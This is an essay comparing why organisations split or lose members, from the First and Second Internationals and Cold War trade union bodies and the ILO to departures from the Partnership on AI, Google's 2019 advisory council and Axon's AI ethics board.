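Musto blames the London Conference above all. He thinks the Jura, Spanish and Italian federations would never have agreed to build political parties, but that a more cautious approach might have kept the Belgians and the Dutch and prevented the British split. If he is right, the International lost the first group to divergence and the second to a badly handled dispute, like the imaginary Companies A and B. He is judging events that didn't happen, but the Belgians' earlier attempt to mediate supports his view.

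Musto and Stekloff also agree that the International had outlived its purpose, because workers in several countries were building their own national parties and unions. This helps explain why both halves ended within a few years, but it explains the split itself less well, because an organisation that has lost its purpose can decline without splitting.

### Anti-war promises with gaps in them

The Second International, founded in Paris in 1889, was a federation of socialist parties that kept control of their own policies. It had no permanent office until 1900, when it set up the International Socialist Bureau in Brussels. The French socialist Édouard Vaillant described the Bureau as a link between the parties, with no power to lead them. In practice the German Social Democratic Party had the most influence. Joll, in *The Second International 1889–1914*, treats the German party's success in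 imposing doctrines and tactics on other parties, notably the French, as one of the main themes of the International's history.

As a European war became more likely, the parties tried to agree on how to prevent it. Haupt (1972) traces the negotiations in *Socialism and the Great War*. At the Stuttgart congress of 1907, Vaillant and the French leader Jean Jaurès proposed a general strike against war. The German delegates refused, and a subcommittee wrote a compromise that committed the parties to oppose war without requiring any particular action. Three radicals, Vladimir Lenin, Rosa Luxemburg and Julius Martov, added a passage saying that if war came anyway, socialists should use the crisis to hasten the end of capitalist rule. Haupt thinks most delegates paid little attention to this passage because it concerned a hypothetical future.

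The resolution left two questions open, which allowed all the main factions to regard it as a victory. One was whether workers should strike. At the Copenhagen congress of 1910, Vaillant and the British socialist Keir Hardie proposed a strike in the industries that supply armies. The Germans objected again, and the delegates passed the proposal to the Bureau to study before the next regular congress.

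The other question was whether socialists could support their own country in a defensive war. The German leader August Bebel said in 1907 that it would be sad if socialists couldn't tell an aggressive war from a defensive one. His party's leading theorist, Karl Kautsky, rejected the distinction as outdated. The International never settled the question, although every government was likely to call its own war defensive.

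In November 1912, during a war in the Balkans, an emergency congress at Basel unanimously adopted a manifesto against war. The manifesto repeated the Stuttgart promises and warned governments that a European war could lead to revolution. The delegates told the Bureau to watch events and keep the parties in contact, but left the decision on a strike to a congress in Vienna, planned first for 1913 and then for August 1914.

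The resolutions' vague wording kept every party in the International but left each unsure what the others would do. A strike against war is especially risky if workers in only one country take part, because it weakens their country's army while the enemy's keeps advancing. German and French workers therefore each needed good reason to believe the others would strike too, and no resolution gave them one.

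### The Brussels meeting

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and the Bureau met in Brussels the next day. Haupt reconstructs the discussion from the official record and the delegates' notes. Victor Adler, the Austrian leader, shocked several delegates by saying that his party could do nothing to stop the war and that the priority was to save its organisation. Hugo Haase, the German party's chairman, promised that his members would do their duty but did not say what that would involve.

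Most of the leaders trusted their own governments. Haase believed that Germany's rulers did not want war and would fight only if Russia attacked. Jaurès was just as sure that the French government wanted peace. Both expected the crisis to remain local or pass, as earlier ones had, so the delegates had little reason to plan for a general war that would begin within days.

The Bureau's main decision was to bring the next congress forward to 9 August and move it to Paris. Someone suggested that the Bureau act at once instead, but Jaurès objected. The Bureau could not make the parties obey, and he thought they would act together only if they had agreed to at a congress.

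It is hard to tell how close the parties were to action, partly because the sources conflict. According to the official record, the Italian delegate Oddino Morgari said that nobody could predict whether Italian workers would strike. But a Spanish and a Swiss delegate separately recorded that he expected a general strike if Italy went to war. Haupt believes the two delegates. Italy stayed neutral that summer, so Morgari's prediction was not tested.

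A French nationalist shot Jaurès dead on 31 July. Germany declared war on Russia the next day and on France two days after that, and the Paris congress never met.

### Whether the German vote caused the collapse

On 3 August the German party's deputies voted 78 to 14 in a private meeting to support the loans to pay for the war. Haase was in the minority, but he accepted party discipline and read out the party's statement of support in parliament on 4 August. The French socialists approved their own government's war measures the same day. The International's president, the Belgian Emile Vandervelde, joined his country's government.

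The socialists who supported the war justified it as national defence, which the Stuttgart resolution had not ruled out. The Germans said they were defending their country against Russia, and the French and Belgians said they were resisting German aggression. The German leaders also feared that the state would suppress their party, and many of their supporters shared the patriotic mood. But an invasion did not make support for the war inevitable. Serbia's two socialist deputies voted against war credits while their country was under attack, and the Russian socialist deputies refused to vote for credits. These parties had much less to lose than the Germans, who had built a vast legal organisation of newspapers, unions and offices.

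Haupt describes three explanations that participants gave afterwards. Lenin argued that reformist leaders had been abandoning revolution for years and had finally betrayed it. Luxemburg concluded that socialists, including herself, had overestimated how far internationalist ideas had reached ordinary workers. Most party leaders pleaded that sudden events had forced them to choose between the International and the nation. Haupt criticises historians who accept the accusation of betrayal and judge the leaders of July 1914 by what happened in August. In his view, the resignation and contradictions already existed, and the war brought them to a crisis.

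Stockton, writing for the Marxist group Workers Power, states that right-wing deputies had assured the German chancellor that they would support war credits whatever their party decided. His account is openly partisan, but if it is correct, the vote was partly settled in advance and the private meeting on 3 August mattered less than it seemed.

A German refusal to vote for the war loans would not have stopped the war. The party held 110 of the 397 seats in parliament, so the loans would have passed without it. A speech in Berlin on 4 August could have done little to change the French vote that day or Belgian socialists' response to the German invasion. The Bureau had already failed to agree on joint action a week earlier. The vote therefore exposed the failure of the anti-war policy rather than causing it.

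The vote also damaged the International itself. Other socialists had treated the German party as a model, and its decision made later cooperation much harder. When some of the parties tried to revive the International in 1919, the Belgians refused to attend a meeting with the Germans. If the Germans had refused the loans or even abstained, the International might have remained a place where socialists from both sides could meet.

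The parties had stayed together through crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans, despite much the same disagreements about strikes and defence. This suggests that the outbreak of war explains the split better than those disagreements do, because it was a far larger crisis than any they had survived. But the earlier crises had never required a party to oppose its own government during a war between the great powers, so they were weak evidence that the parties would keep their promises.

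### Three Internationals, then two

In September 1915, 38 socialists opposed to the war met at Zimmerwald in Switzerland. They issued a joint appeal for peace without annexations but disagreed about what should follow. Lenin's group wanted to break with the old International and form a new revolutionary one. Most of the others wanted to end the war and hoped to restore the old International. Lenin thought the vote of August 1914 had changed what the International was. Opponents of women priests in the Church of England later felt the same way about their church.

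After the Russian Revolution, Lenin had the means to build a rival. Reformist parties met in Berne in February 1919 to revive the Second International, and the Communist International held its first congress in Moscow a month later. Many parties that had turned against the war were interested in joining the Moscow body. In 1920 it adopted 21 conditions of admission, which were meant to keep out anyone who might behave as the socialist leaders had in 1914. A party had to:

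- call itself communist and adopt strict central discipline;
- obey the decisions of the International and its executive in Moscow;
- remove reformists and moderates from responsible posts;
- expel members who rejected the conditions.

The Communist International's conditions for admission split parties that would probably have preferred to join whole. A majority of Germany's Independent Social Democrats, who had left the main party during the war, accepted them in October 1920, and the minority continued as a separate party. The French party split in December, and most of its members became communists. In Italy the communists were the minority, and they left to found their own party in January 1921. The disagreements were years old, but the conditions forced members to choose a side, and so determined when each party split and who ended up on each side. They also made a split harder to avoid,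 because a party could not join and keep its moderates.

Parties that rejected both Berne and Moscow formed the Vienna Union in February 1921. Its secretary was Friedrich Adler, who had accompanied his father Victor to the Brussels meeting and disagreed with his pessimism. The Vienna Union hoped to reunite all three bodies, which met in Berlin in April 1922 but could not agree to work together. In May 1923 the Vienna and Berne bodies merged at Hamburg to form the Labour and Socialist International, which the communists did not join.

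The reunion was possible partly because the war was over and the parties no longer had to vote for it. Competition from the communists also gave the other parties a reason to combine. The dispute with Moscow was harder to settle because neither side had changed its policy on revolution, dictatorship or central control.

### The six questions

The First International split after its leaders tried to turn a loose agreement into a binding one. The Second International kept its agreement loose. When war came in August 1914, no party resigned from it, but its members could not act together.

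| Question | First International | Second International |
|---|---|---|
| Who left or refused? | The Jura, Spanish and Italian federations, then the Belgians, the Dutch and some of the British; the Blanquists left separately | Most of the large parties in countries at war refused to apply the joint policy |
| How far had they diverged? | Far in the Jura, Spain and Italy; much less in Belgium and the Netherlands | Far on strikes and national defence, since at least 1907 |
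| What was the trigger? | The London resolutions of 1871, then the votes at The Hague | The outbreak of war, then the votes for war credits |
| What reason did they give? | The independence of each federation | National defence |
| Who followed? | Federations that already shared the grievance | Parties on both sides within days, but not the Serbian or Russian deputies |
| What became of the body? | It split in two, and both halves faded within about five years | It was hollowed out in 1914; three bodies followed, and two of them merged in 1923 |

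## Case histories of world trade union bodies and the International Labour Organization, 1945–2006

The merger of 1923 reunited most non-communist socialists but left the communists outside, and trade unions had divided in much the same way. The unions came back together in October 1945, when delegates in Paris founded the World Federation of Trade Unions. Its leading members were the Soviet unions, the British Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) from the United States. The CIO's older American rival, the American Federation of Labor (AFL), refused to join. In 1949 the British, the CIO and most other Western members left to found a competing body, and the two never reunited. American unions later left the new body and then rejoined it, and the United States did the same with the International Labour Organization.

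### Joining and refusing in 1945

In 1941 Walter Citrine, the TUC's general secretary, set up a wartime committee with the Soviet unions to raise arms production for the Red Army. According to *American Labour's Cold War Abroad*, a 2018 history by Anthony Carew, Citrine told the AFL that pro-Soviet feeling in Britain had made a link of this kind unavoidable. He said the TUC's leaders had acted first to prevent people more sympathetic to the Soviet Union from controlling it.

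The Soviet unions and the CIO also had a practical reason to want a new body. The existing one, the International Federation of Trade Unions, accepted only one member per country. The AFL had taken the American place in 1937, partly to keep the CIO out, and in 1939 it threatened to leave if the Soviet unions came in. The TUC called a world conference for February 1945 only to exchange views, but the CIO and Soviet delegates used it to start work on a replacement.

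That September George Meany, the AFL's secretary-treasurer, told the TUC's annual congress why his federation would stay away. He said that the Soviet unions were instruments of the state, that the CIO had divided American workers, and that the existing international should have called the conference. Some delegates hissed. His last reason looks like a pretext, since Citrine replied that the AFL would have objected strongly to such a conference anyway, but the AFL had acted on the other two since the 1930s. The AFL, the most obvious outlier, therefore never joined the World Federation, and its absence should have made the new body easier to hold together.

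### From the secretariats to the Marshall Plan

The federation worked fairly smoothly for its first 18 months. In *The Schism Within the World Federation of Trade Unions*, Carew attributes this partly to the good relations between Citrine, Sidney Hillman of the CIO and Vasily Kuznetsov of the Soviet unions. Citrine and Hillman had both gone by the summer of 1946. Arthur Deakin, the British transport workers' leader, became president and was much more suspicious of the Soviet unions.

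The members were already arguing about the international trade secretariats, which linked unions in the same industry across borders. The founders had planned to turn these secretariats into departments of the World Federation, but the two sides could not agree on how much independence the secretariats would keep. The TUC had said from the start that its membership depended on a settlement. Western members also complained about the federation's Paris headquarters, where communists controlled publicity. Between November 1947 and February 1948, the federation's bulletin printed a series of statements against the Marshall Plan and none in favour.

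The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to rebuild Europe, became the main quarrel soon after it was announced in June 1947. The Soviet Union rejected it, and that autumn the Cominform, a new organisation of communist parties, denounced it as a scheme for American domination. Most Western unions wanted the aid. In November the CIO asked the federation's executive board to discuss the plan, and the board agreed to do so at its next meeting, which members expected in February 1948. Kuznetsov then cabled that no responsible Soviet official could come because of a collective bargaining campaign. The New Zealand Press Association's *Refused by Russia* reported that diplomats and union officials in Washington thought the federation had effectively ended.

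In March 1948, Western unions, including the AFL, met in London to support the Marshall Plan, but the British TUC and the American CIO kept their seats in the World Federation of Trade Unions. When the federation's board finally met in Rome at the end of April, nobody discussed the plan. The Soviet delegates accepted closer supervision of the headquarters, and the two sides agreed to a truce.

Carew argues that the TUC's leaders already expected a break but doubted that their members would follow them. At the September 1947 congress, delegates reacted with great hostility when an AFL speaker attacked the World Federation. In September 1948 pro-communist delegates forced a vote on the federation, and the leadership won overwhelmingly. Talks with the secretariats collapsed later that month. In October the TUC proposed that the federation suspend its activities, but the Soviet unions refused.

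In January 1949 the British, CIO and Dutch representatives walked out of the executive board. Many other Western federations followed by the summer, but the largest French and Italian ones, both led by communists, stayed. In December unions from 53 countries founded the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions (ICFTU) in London. The AFL and the CIO both joined, on roughly equal terms, after the CIO promised to expel its communists.

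### What broke the World Federation

The TUC gave the failed talks with the secretariats as its reason for leaving the World Federation of Trade Unions. Carew thinks the real reason was the Marshall Plan, and the Soviet response supports him. The Soviet unions had remained open to further talks with the secretariats, and after the TUC's ultimatum they privately offered to give up the federation's general secretary. If the TUC had mainly wanted better administration or independent secretariats, it would have had good reason to keep negotiating.

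In March 1949 the leaders who had walked out explained their decision more fully in an appeal to other unions to leave too. According to the newspaper report *World Federation of Trade Unions No Longer Exists*, they cited the Marshall Plan as a factor that ruled out reconciliation with the communists, and also mentioned the secretariats. Before the walkout, according to Carew, the TUC had tried to keep the break from being linked to the plan, partly because such a link would have led the communists to portray their opponents as splitters. Even the metalworkers' secretariat, which had a direct interest in the quarrel over independence, gave the coming Cold War as the main reason for the split in an anniversary article on the website of IndustriALL, a global union federation.

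The secretariats were partly an excuse, but their leaders also sincerely feared that a communist-dominated federation would leave them powerless. Since long before the Marshall Plan, they had also disagreed with the Soviet unions about whether a union exists to bargain for its members or to help the state raise production.

A different explanation is that Western governments were responsible for the split. The British Foreign Office appointed an official in 1947 to keep the TUC close to Foreign Office policy, and its secret propaganda department supplied trade unionists with anti-communist material. The US State Department repeatedly pressed the CIO to take a harder line. Governments also paid for some of the unions' work abroad. *American Labour's Cold War Abroad* describes secret Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funding of both American federations, which became public only in the second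 half of the 1960s.

But these governments did not get everything they wanted. In 1947 the Foreign Office wanted the TUC to stay in the World Federation and help stabilize it. American diplomats and the AFL then wanted a quick split, but the TUC refused to rush. It twice stopped the AFL from turning a committee on the Marshall Plan into a rival international. Carew relies heavily on diplomats' files, so his account is more likely to exaggerate their influence than to understate it. Even so, he describes the British government as urging the TUC to do what it was already inclined to do.

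Propaganda may have helped to change the mood of British union members between the congresses of 1947 and 1948, but so may the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, which began that June. Nobody can now separate the effects of the propaganda from those of the events.

Carew concludes that the split was an "inevitable outcome", unless the federation had avoided every contentious subject and become impotent. His verdict may owe something to hindsight, but *Break-up of the Trade Union International?*, an editorial in a socialist journal, argued before the walkout that a break would only formalise a deep existing division. The war had hidden that division, and the Marshall Plan exposed it because Western unions could not support the aid and also accept the Soviet line against it. The division explains which unions ended up on each side,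 but the Marshall Plan does more to explain the timing of the break.

### The American exit of 1969

Members of the ICFTU agreed to avoid the World Federation but disagreed about how to treat other communist unions. In 1955 the AFL and the CIO merged as the AFL-CIO under Meany, and the ICFTU adopted an AFL proposal that ruled out contact with any communist organisation, though it had no way to enforce this policy. According to *American Labour's Cold War Abroad*, TUC leaders visited Yugoslavia after accepting an invitation in 1963, and visited the Soviet Union in 1966. The German union federation sent a delegation to the Soviet Union two months later. Its chairman, Ludwig Rosenberg, had explained to Meany that the West German government wanted unions to take part in such exchanges, and Meany had replied angrily, using the phrase "so-called trade unions" 18 times.

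Meany's views had hardly changed since his speech to the TUC in 1945. The European unions' views had changed more, as their governments tried to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. In earlier disputes, the AFL had shown its dissatisfaction without leaving the ICFTU. It boycotted the ICFTU for a time in 1952, and Meany later helped to drive out one general secretary and undermine the next. By the late 1960s the AFL-CIO ran much of its foreign work through three regional institutes of its own, so it had less need of the ICFTU.

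A dispute with the United Auto Workers triggered the AFL-CIO's departure from the ICFTU, which it announced early in 1969. The auto workers' president, Walter Reuther, was as anti-communist as Meany, but he thought unions should debate communists and fight the poverty that helped them recruit. The auto workers left the AFL-CIO in 1968 and applied to join the ICFTU separately. The ICFTU's general secretary, Harm Buiter, kept their cheque for $18,750 in dues while the application was in doubt, and Meany accused him of conspiring with them.

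This case offers unusually good evidence about the cause, because the remaining members tried to remove the trigger. *American Labour's Cold War Abroad* follows the talks through four meetings:

- In Geneva in June 1969, Meany spoke for an hour and a half about Buiter's conduct. The next month the ICFTU's leaders kept the auto workers' application off the agenda of its congress.
- In New York in October, Meany repeated that the ICFTU had to reject the auto workers, but would not say what he might ask for next. The executive board soon rejected them.
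- In Florida in February 1970, Meany said that he was satisfied, then immediately objected to contacts with Soviet unions. Heinz-Oskar Vetter, Rosenberg's successor, had visited Moscow two months earlier, and Meany told him that the AFL-CIO would not belong to the same organisation as the Germans if such contacts developed.
- In Geneva in June 1970, Lane Kirkland, the AFL-CIO's secretary-treasurer, said that it no longer considered the ICFTU a useful channel for promoting trade unionism.

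The auto workers' application seems not to have been the real cause of the split, because after it was rejected the AFL-CIO stayed out and Meany raised a policy difference that was years old. Jay Lovestone, his adviser on foreign affairs, wrote in January 1970 that the AFL-CIO would probably have rejoined but for Vetter's trip to Moscow. He may have been right, but Meany had opposed such contacts for years, and another like it would probably have caused the same trouble.

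Bargaining also played a part. The AFL-CIO found it had at least as much influence from outside as it had had as a member, which gave Meany little reason to settle. This weakens the evidence for divergence, because a member that gains by staying out may keep finding new objections. But Meany had stated his objection to communist contacts in detail long before he had anything to gain from it.

No other member followed the AFL-CIO out of the ICFTU. Some European unions were pleased, because they expected the auto workers to be a more congenial partner. The ICFTU ended up with neither the AFL-CIO nor the auto workers, and faced losing 17 percent of its fee income. Its European members helped found the European Trade Union Confederation in 1973. The British insisted on leaving the word "free" out of the new confederation's name, and it soon admitted Italy's communist-led federation.

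The other members had started to move before the AFL-CIO left, so its departure did not start the shift. *A Cold War Thaw in the International Working Class Movement* (Devinatz, 2013) examines a possible thaw between the ICFTU and the World Federation that began as early as 1967.

The AFL-CIO rejoined in the early 1980s. Meany had retired in 1979. The Christian Science Monitor's *Auto union brass affirms move to rejoin AFL-CIO* (1981) reported that the auto workers' executive board had voted to rejoin the AFL-CIO after a 13-year separation. In Poland, workers had founded Solidarity, a union independent of the communist state, in 1980, and helping it gave American and European unions a common cause.

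A change of leader alone doesn't explain the return well, because the new president, Kirkland, had delivered the final refusal in 1970. IDEE's *AFL-CIO Support for Solidarity* (2016) finds no significant difference between his foreign policy and Meany's, but describes how events in Poland led Kirkland to present his policy as a defence of freedom of association everywhere. European unions could accept that aim more easily than a ban on talking to communists.

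### The International Labour Organization

After leaving the ICFTU, the AFL-CIO put more effort into the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets standards for working conditions. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. This structure depends on employers and unions being independent of the government. A government that controls both can count on four votes instead of two.

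The AFL had objected to Soviet membership since the 1950s for this reason. In 1970 the ILO's new director-general, Wilfred Jenks, appointed a Soviet official as an assistant director-general. Meany complained to the US Congress, which withheld the American dues for the second half of the year. This was a serious threat because the United States supplied about a quarter of the ILO's budget. The country later paid what it owed and remained a member.

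In June 1975 the conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as an observer, and the American workers' delegation walked out. That November Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. His letter made four complaints:

- Governments had undermined the independence of workers' and employers' representatives.
- The ILO condemned human rights violations in some countries but overlooked them in others.
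- The conference had condemned member states without following the ILO's own procedures for investigating them.
- Delegates spent more and more time on political questions that had little to do with labour.

Kissinger also wrote that the United States did not want to leave. The notice therefore began as an attempt to bargain. Other members had two years to respond, but they did not satisfy the American critics in time. President Jimmy Carter's diplomats and several European governments urged him to keep the United States in the ILO, while the AFL-CIO and the US Chamber of Commerce, which represented American employers, wanted him to withdraw. Carter let the notice take effect in November 1977.

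The ILO cut staff and programmes, and some governments made voluntary payments to cover part of the loss. No other state followed the United States in leaving. Over the next two years the remaining members examined complaints about workers' rights in communist countries, including the Soviet Union. When the United States returned in February 1980, President Carter cited these investigations, along with greater independence for worker and employer delegates, stronger due process and less politics.

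These reforms closely match the four complaints, which is good evidence that leaving worked as a bargaining tactic. But the PLO's observer status, which had triggered the exit, was still in place when the United States returned. The timing also suggests other reasons for the return. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan two months earlier, and the American government may have wanted another forum in which to criticise it. Meany, the ILO's most determined American critic, had also retired.

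### A rival body or a way back

| Question | World Federation, 1949 | ICFTU, 1969 | ILO, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who left or refused? | The British, the CIO and the Dutch; the AFL had never joined | The AFL-CIO | The United States |
| How far had they diverged? | Far on the purpose of unions, though the war had hidden it | Far on contacts with communist unions, and increasingly so | Far on Soviet influence and political resolutions |
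| What was the trigger? | The failed talks with the secretariats, after a year of dispute over the Marshall Plan | The auto workers' application | The PLO's admission as an observer |
| What reason did they give? | The secretariats, then also the Marshall Plan | The auto workers' application and Buiter's conduct, then contacts with communists | Kissinger's four complaints |
| Who followed? | Most Western federations | Nobody | Nobody |
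| What became of the body? | It survived as a mainly communist federation | It survived with less money, and the AFL-CIO returned | It cut its budget and reformed, and the United States returned |

The unions that left in 1949 formed a rival body, while the AFL-CIO, which left in 1969, and the United States, which left in 1977, both returned. The number of members who left explains this difference better than how far they had diverged from the other members, since the divergence was wide in all three cases. The 1949 unions had enough members and money for a world body of their own, and they had begun to plan it before they left. The AFL-CIO and the United States each left alone. Each could fund its own projects, but neither could replace a forum whose value came from the other members.

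Forming a rival body also makes it harder to return to the original one. The ICFTU had its own staff, leaders and policies, and for about 20 years it refused any collaboration with the World Federation. Merging would have meant giving up its founding principle. The AFL-CIO and the American government only had to decide that membership was worthwhile again. They had also kept some links, since the AFL-CIO stayed in the ICFTU's regional organisation for the Americas and the United States stayed in the UN.

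The two American exits show that the issue that triggers an exit can matter very little once the member has left. The AFL-CIO stayed out of the ICFTU for more than a decade, even though the ICFTU rejected the auto workers. The ILO kept the PLO as an observer, yet the United States returned in just over two years. The leavers wanted each body to change its wider policy, which the ILO partly did and the ICFTU did not.

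However, these cases are not independent. The AFL refused to join the World Federation and worked for its collapse, and as the AFL-CIO it left the ICFTU and pressed the US government to leave the ILO. Meany had a leading part in all three. With a less stubborn president, the organisation might have behaved differently each time, and the returns to the ICFTU and the ILO both came soon after he retired. So the three breaks are good evidence that one member's settled policy can outlast many disputes, but much weaker evidence that most members behave the same way.

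### The merger of 2006

The ICFTU dissolved on 31 October 2006 and merged with the World Confederation of Labour to form the International Trade Union Confederation. The merger ended a division that predated the 1949 split. Labour File's *From the Old Trade Union Internationals to the New* points out that the World Confederation had begun as an international federation of Christian unions, most of which had stayed outside the World Federation in 1945.

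By 2006 the reasons for keeping Christian and secular unions apart had weakened. The World Confederation had dropped "Christian" from its name in 1968, and many of its European members had worked alongside ICFTU unions in the European Trade Union Confederation since the 1970s. Both internationals also had to deal with companies that could move production between countries. They had quarrelled less bitterly than the communists and their opponents, so neither had to admit it had been wrong.

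The end of communist rule in Europe removed most of the reason for the 1949 split. Unions from the former Soviet bloc joined the ICFTU, whose membership rose from 87 million in 1988 to 100 million in 1992 and about 155 million by 2006. France's largest communist-led federation left the World Federation in the 1990s and joined the new confederation at its founding. These unions changed affiliation one by one, after the governments behind the split had fallen or changed.

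The World Federation itself did not take part. It had lost most of its members and money when the Soviet Union collapsed, but it moved its headquarters from Prague to Athens in January 2006 and began recruiting again. It claimed 105 million members in 2022.

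## AI partnerships and ethics boards that lost members, 2016–2026

Human rights groups and professors who leave an AI company's partnership or ethics board usually lack the members and money that allowed unions to found a rival body after leaving the World Federation of Trade Unions in 1949. The company mainly loses their expertise and the credit it gains from consulting them. Whether this hurts the company depends a good deal on how many leave and how publicly.

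### The Partnership on AI

AI researchers from six technology companies formally set up the Partnership on AI in late 2016, and those companies gave it its early grants, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Six directors from non-profit organisations joined the board in 2017, and the bylaws require companies and non-profits to have equal numbers of seats.

Equal board seats give the non-profits only limited influence, because directors guide the overall strategy and approve new members but don't decide what a project concludes. The Partnership on AI says this keeps directors from dictating findings, even when those findings run against the founding companies' profits. Staff write the policy papers, with advice from committees of invited partners and outside experts. The Partnership on AI's *How We Work* describes meetings, workshops and pilots but no vote by the partners, so they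 can argue against a conclusion but can't vote it down.

Foundations such as Ford and Sloan have given grants, and companies pay an annual contribution that they can't earmark for a particular project. This makes it harder for a company to buy a conclusion, though staff may still worry that a company will stop paying if they offend it.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. It was sceptical from the start. When it announced that it was joining, in *Artificial intelligence*, it argued that ethical principles were only a first step and that AI also needed binding safeguards.

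In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also complained that members disagreed too radically to produce anything Access Now could use. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership's publications would never match that position.

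The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use it. According to VentureBeat, two of its founders, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, said it decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always in the best position to take a stance. It had opposed algorithms that assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The contrast fits the suspicion that the Partnership avoided taking positions on its funders' products, but two decisions are too few to establish a pattern.

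Lyons also answered the complaint about influence, saying that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years and that changing industry practice took time. As an example of progress, she said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). She said there were other examples, in work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies, which makes her reply hard to check. Joining a contest is also weak evidence that a company has changed how it does business. Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales of facial recognition to American police that June during mass protests, which gave Access Now some reason to think that outside pressure worked better.

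Other members shared Access Now's views. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had all led or supported bans on facial recognition, and all three were still members when it left. Access Now's disagreement with the companies explains its dissatisfaction, but not why it resigned while they stayed. The groups more likely differed in how much they thought they gained from attending. Access Now had joined to change corporate behaviour and decided after a year that its time was better spent elsewhere.

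### Baidu and the question of fracture

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had left four months earlier. It had joined in 2018 as the first Chinese member and was still the only one when it left. Will Knight of Wired reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that Baidu was said to have cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. In a passage of the article that Slashdot (2020) reproduced, Lyons said the company hoped to return in 2021.

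The Partnership on AI's membership fee can't have mattered much to a company of Baidu's size. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* gives Wired's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars, and $300,000 would have been about 0.002 percent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. The same article reports that experts blamed the departure on rising tension between the United States and China. They may well be right, but a department told to cut its budget might drop a small membership without any political motive, and nobody has published evidence from inside the company. Baidu was still missing from the partner list in 2025.

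Neither departure was followed by a visible wave of others. The Partnership had more than 100 members when Access Now left, 128 in 16 countries according to its *Annual Report 24* (2025), and more than 150 according to its July 2026 press release. One of the newer partners, Concordia AI, has an office in Beijing. In July 2026, the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, co-led a session of the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

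The Partnership on AI kept growing after it lost Access Now, a campaigning group that wanted bans, and a Chinese company that may have left for political reasons. This looks much more like the loss of two outliers than a fracture. However, the partner list in its 2025 annual report omits Amnesty, the EFF and Human Rights Watch, which all belonged in 2020, though it includes the ACLU and another free speech group, Article 19. The list gives no dates or reasons. If the three missing groups left over the same complaint as Access Now, the Partnership slowly lost many of its human rights groups while its total membership rose.

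Whether the Partnership on AI has hollowed out depends on what it was for. It calls itself an "honest broker" in *Global Consensus on AI is Fragmented*, and a broker has good reason not to take sides when its members disagree over a ban. By that standard it is doing better than in 2020. Access Now wanted it to change what companies did, and there is little evidence that it has. Finlay herself said in 2026 that the field of responsible AI had plenty of principles but lacked proof of good practice. The Partnership has invited organisations to record their actions and progress on a new website, which is due to open to the public in spring 2027. This should help, although the organisations that have made the least progress can decline to take part.

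### Google's advisory council

Google announced an external advisory council on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April. The council had eight members, mostly academics, who were to meet four times that year and advise on topics such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. She had publicly opposed the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

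Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew on 30 March, saying only that the council was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of Google employees published a petition to remove James, and more than 2,000 colleagues signed it. They objected to her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and argued that her appointment gave someone with those views power over technology that already served both groups badly. Google's defenders replied that a council advising on products for everyone should include conservatives.

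Luciano Floridi, a philosopher on the council, called James's appointment a grave error and asked for her removal, but did not resign. Google then dissolved the whole council, saying it could not function as the company had wanted. James later complained in the Washington Post that she had offered help and been met with hostility.

The dispute was over the views of one member, James, but the pressure that ended the council came from Google employees rather than from the other members. The council never met, so nobody knows whether the others could have worked with her. The employees had no seats on the council but had a great deal of influence over the company. A staff protest in 2018 had already led Google to let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse. Removing James would have pleased the petitioners and probably brought accusations of bias from Republicans, while keeping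 her would have prolonged the protest. The council had done no work yet, so Google had little to lose by abandoning it.

James's views were publicly known when Google chose her, and she and the petitioners disagreed widely. Their disagreement became a problem only because Google put her on an ethics panel. If Google had appointed someone else or discussed the choice with staff first, the council would probably have met at least once.

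### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, had consulted an AI ethics board for several years by 2022. That spring, the company asked the board about a small trial of drones that carried Tasers, for use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need.

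On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live-streaming cameras. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the chair of Axon's ethics board, told The Markup that he had begged Rick Smith, the chief executive, not to announce the plan before consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

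Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022 over the company's plan for an active shooter response drone. Fortune (2022) gives the board's size as 12, but Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) puts it at 13. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". They objected that the plan involved constant surveillance, which they had warned Axon against for years, and had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They also said Axon had broken its commitment to consult them.

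Judging by the vote and the resignations, the broken promise seems to have mattered a great deal. If all 12 members voted on the trial, at least one of the four who supported it also resigned. That person was willing to see Axon test an armed drone but not to stay on the board after this announcement. The argument is weaker if the board had a thirteenth member who didn't vote.

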